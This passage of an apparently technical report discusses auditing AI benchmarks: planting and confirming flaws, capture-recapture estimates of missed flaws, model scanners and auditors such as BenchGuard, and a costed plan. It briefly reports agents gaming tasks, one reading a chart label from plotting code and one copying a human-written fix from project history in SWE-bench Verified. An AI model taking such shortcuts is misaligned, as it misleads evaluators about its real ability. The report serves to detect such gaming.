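The next step is to add a set of natural flaws as a reference point. If a verifier ranks much higher on planted flaws than on natural ones, it may be detecting traces of editing or benefiting from its similarity to the models that planted the flaws.

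Natural flaws take a lot of work to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tests "scanners", models that read records of AI agents taking a benchmark and look for defects in the benchmark itself. The researchers calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed defects for a usable estimate of the share of defects a scanner catches. If one record in ten contains a defect, people would have to read about 1,000 records to find that many, and the team had trouble reaching its target. Starting with published corrections or bug fixes takes less work, but it limits the sample to errors that someone has already noticed.

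People should then audit the planted flaws, concentrating on those that few verifiers find, because invalid items are more common among them. This focus yields more confirmed defects per hour of work. Mohl and colleagues sampled in a similar way, aiming for 25 records from each benchmark that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. They then weighted the results to represent the whole set, as Ebadian and colleagues did in their audit.

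Reviewers should reach a verdict before they see a model's output. In Mohl and colleagues' study, people labelled the development data without the scanners' output but saw it when they labelled the final test data. For one type of defect, unclear instructions about answer format, agreement between people and the GPT-5.4 scanner rose from a weighted kappa of 0.19 on the development data to 0.74 on the test data. Performance usually falls on new data, so the scanner's output may have swayed the reviewers. But the two sets came partly from different benchmarks, which could also explain the rise.

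### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. A benchmark builder can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to the unrecorded flaws in a set of texts. If one verifier finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

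*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

The second verifier finds a share *m*/*n*₁ of the flaws that the first one found. If it finds the same share of all flaws, then *n*₂/*N* equals *m*/*n*₁, which gives the formula. The assumption fails when the two verifiers tend to find the same flaws. In the table below, each verifier finds 60 of 100 flaws.

| Error correlation (φ) | Flaws both find | Flaws at least one finds | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both | True number missed by both |
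|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.34 | 44 | 76 | 82 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 72 | 75 | 3 | 28 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the builder would conclude that only 3 flaws remain when there are 28, because shared blind spots produce the same large overlap as a nearly complete search.

Song's experiment tests the formula, because the texts contained 150 planted errors. The formula estimates only about 102 (56 × 64 / 35) from the errors that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found.

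The shortfall is smaller in data from Mohl and colleagues. Human reviewers confirmed that an agent had access to the answer in 62 of the records they reviewed. The GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged 52 of these and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner 32. Together they had flagged 53, with 31 flagged by both, which gives an estimate of 54 such records. The correlation between the scanners' errors on the 62 records is about 0.37, close to the average in SynthAVE. The sample deliberately included many flagged records, and the reviewers may have missed some cases.

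False reports, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each verifier in the last row of the table also made 20 false reports, and none of these were shared, the formula would give 80 × 80 / 48, or about 133. People therefore have to confirm the findings before anyone applies the formula.

Estimating the total number of flaws separately for easy and hard flaws can help. Suppose two verifiers each find 90% of 50 easy flaws and 30% of 50 hard ones, independently within each group. The pooled estimate is 80, but the two separate estimates add up to the correct 100. Separating the flaws this way requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the verifiers' results. Human disagreement explained little of the correlation in Kohli's study, so sorting flaws by how hard people find them may not help much.

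The builder can also use planted flaws to correct the estimate, because their number is known. In Song's experiment, the true total was 1.46 times the estimate from two models' findings. If the same models' findings gave an estimate of 60 natural errors in similar texts, the corrected figure would be about 88. This assumes that their findings overlap as much on natural errors as on planted ones, which no one can confirm without a more complete search.

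### Models as auditors of benchmarks

Models can also look for defects in a finished benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment, and asks it to find errors and contradictions. BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that annotators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions named the wrong data file. In another, they required molecules in a chemical notation, but the scoring program checked for drug names.

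These 12 defects can't show how many the tool misses, because the audit discovered them. A fairer test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The best of five models identified 13 of these exactly, and the five combined identified 20. If the models' misses had been statistically independent, with the same individual success rates, the five combined would have missed about one issue instead of four.

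A model matched the tool's findings to the experts' revisions, and the researchers checked every exact match by hand and found no mistakes. Four of the six researchers are affiliated with Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, but they state that the experts worked independently of the tool. The audit cost less than $15. However, the five models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, which someone has to sort through. Accepting only issues that at least three models identified would save work but keep just 11 of the 24.

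Using models as auditors brings back some of the circularity. Having people confirm the findings removes false alarms but does not catch defects that every auditor missed. This risk is smaller for contradictions between documents, which a model can often notice without deep knowledge of the subject. Of the 24 BIXBench issues, 21 involved missing or ambiguous information in the question.

The risk is greater for planted flaws. If an inserter makes a harmless edit and writes a persuasive explanation of why it is a flaw, the edit, the explanation and the answer key are all consistent. To notice the problem, the auditor has to judge the science, and it may make the same mistake as the inserter. An automated audit is therefore better at finding a misplaced edit or a faulty scoring rule than at deciding whether a flaw is real.

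Mohl and colleagues tested scanners that examine what agents do, which can reveal defects that aren't obvious from the task files. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an agent was supposed to run three programs and read a label from the resulting chart, but it took the label from the plotting code. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the human-written fix in the project's history and copied it. Human reviewers confirmed both cases.

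The scanners' reliability varied widely. GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 70% of the records in which an agent had access to the answer, with a false alarm rate of 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Sonnet caught only 17% of failures in the software tools that agents use. Both scanners also flagged almost every record from a cybersecurity benchmark, probably because its tasks require the agent to look for hidden information.

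GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also produced many of the records they scanned. Comparing each scanner's recall on its own records with its recall on the other model's would show whether it misses its own shortcuts. For a planted-flaw benchmark, scanners could search each verifier's reasoning for signs that the verifier had detected an odd phrase rather than the flaw.

### An illustrative plan for 500 items

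The following plan is illustrative and has not been tested. It assumes a budget of $14,000, with $12,000 for 200 hours of expert time at $60 an hour and $2,000 for model use.

Models from three companies each plant 80 flaws in different source texts, for a total of 240. The benchmark also includes 100 natural flaws, 80 untouched texts and 80 harmless control edits. Programs check whatever they can, and no model filters the items for difficulty. An automated audit would use about $145 of the model budget at BenchGuard's cost per task. Four verifiers, including one from a company whose models planted no flaws, then take the whole test.

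| Work for experts | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the natural flaws | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Review 120 planted flaws, two experts each | 240 | 15 | 60 |
| Check that the control edits are harmless | 80 | 15 | 20 |
| Check half of the untouched texts | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Judge reports that match nothing in the key | 200 | 12 | 40 |
| Settle disagreements | – | – | 10 |
| Total | – | – | 200 |

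The experts audit the planted flaws after the verifiers have taken the test. Suppose no verifier finds 60 of the flaws, one or two verifiers find 80, and three or four find 100. The experts review all 60 in the hardest group, 35 in the middle group and 25 in the easiest, and reject 18, 3 and 1 of them. The estimated number of invalid flaws is then

18 + 80 × 3/35 + 100 × 1/25 ≈ 29,

or 12% of the 240. Removing the 22 rejected flaws leaves 218, of which about 7, or 3%, are probably still invalid.

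Before these removals, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for recall near 50% on the 160 flaws from two inserters, about 10 points for recall on the natural flaws, and about 6 points for a false alarm rate near 20%. Comparing two verifiers from companies that both inserted flaws is harder, because only the third company's 80 flaws are neutral. If the verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.34, their recall on those flaws has to differ by about 13 points to be statistically significant. With four times as many planted flaws, about 6 points would be enough. Most of the extra cost would be for models rather than people, because the experts review only a sample.
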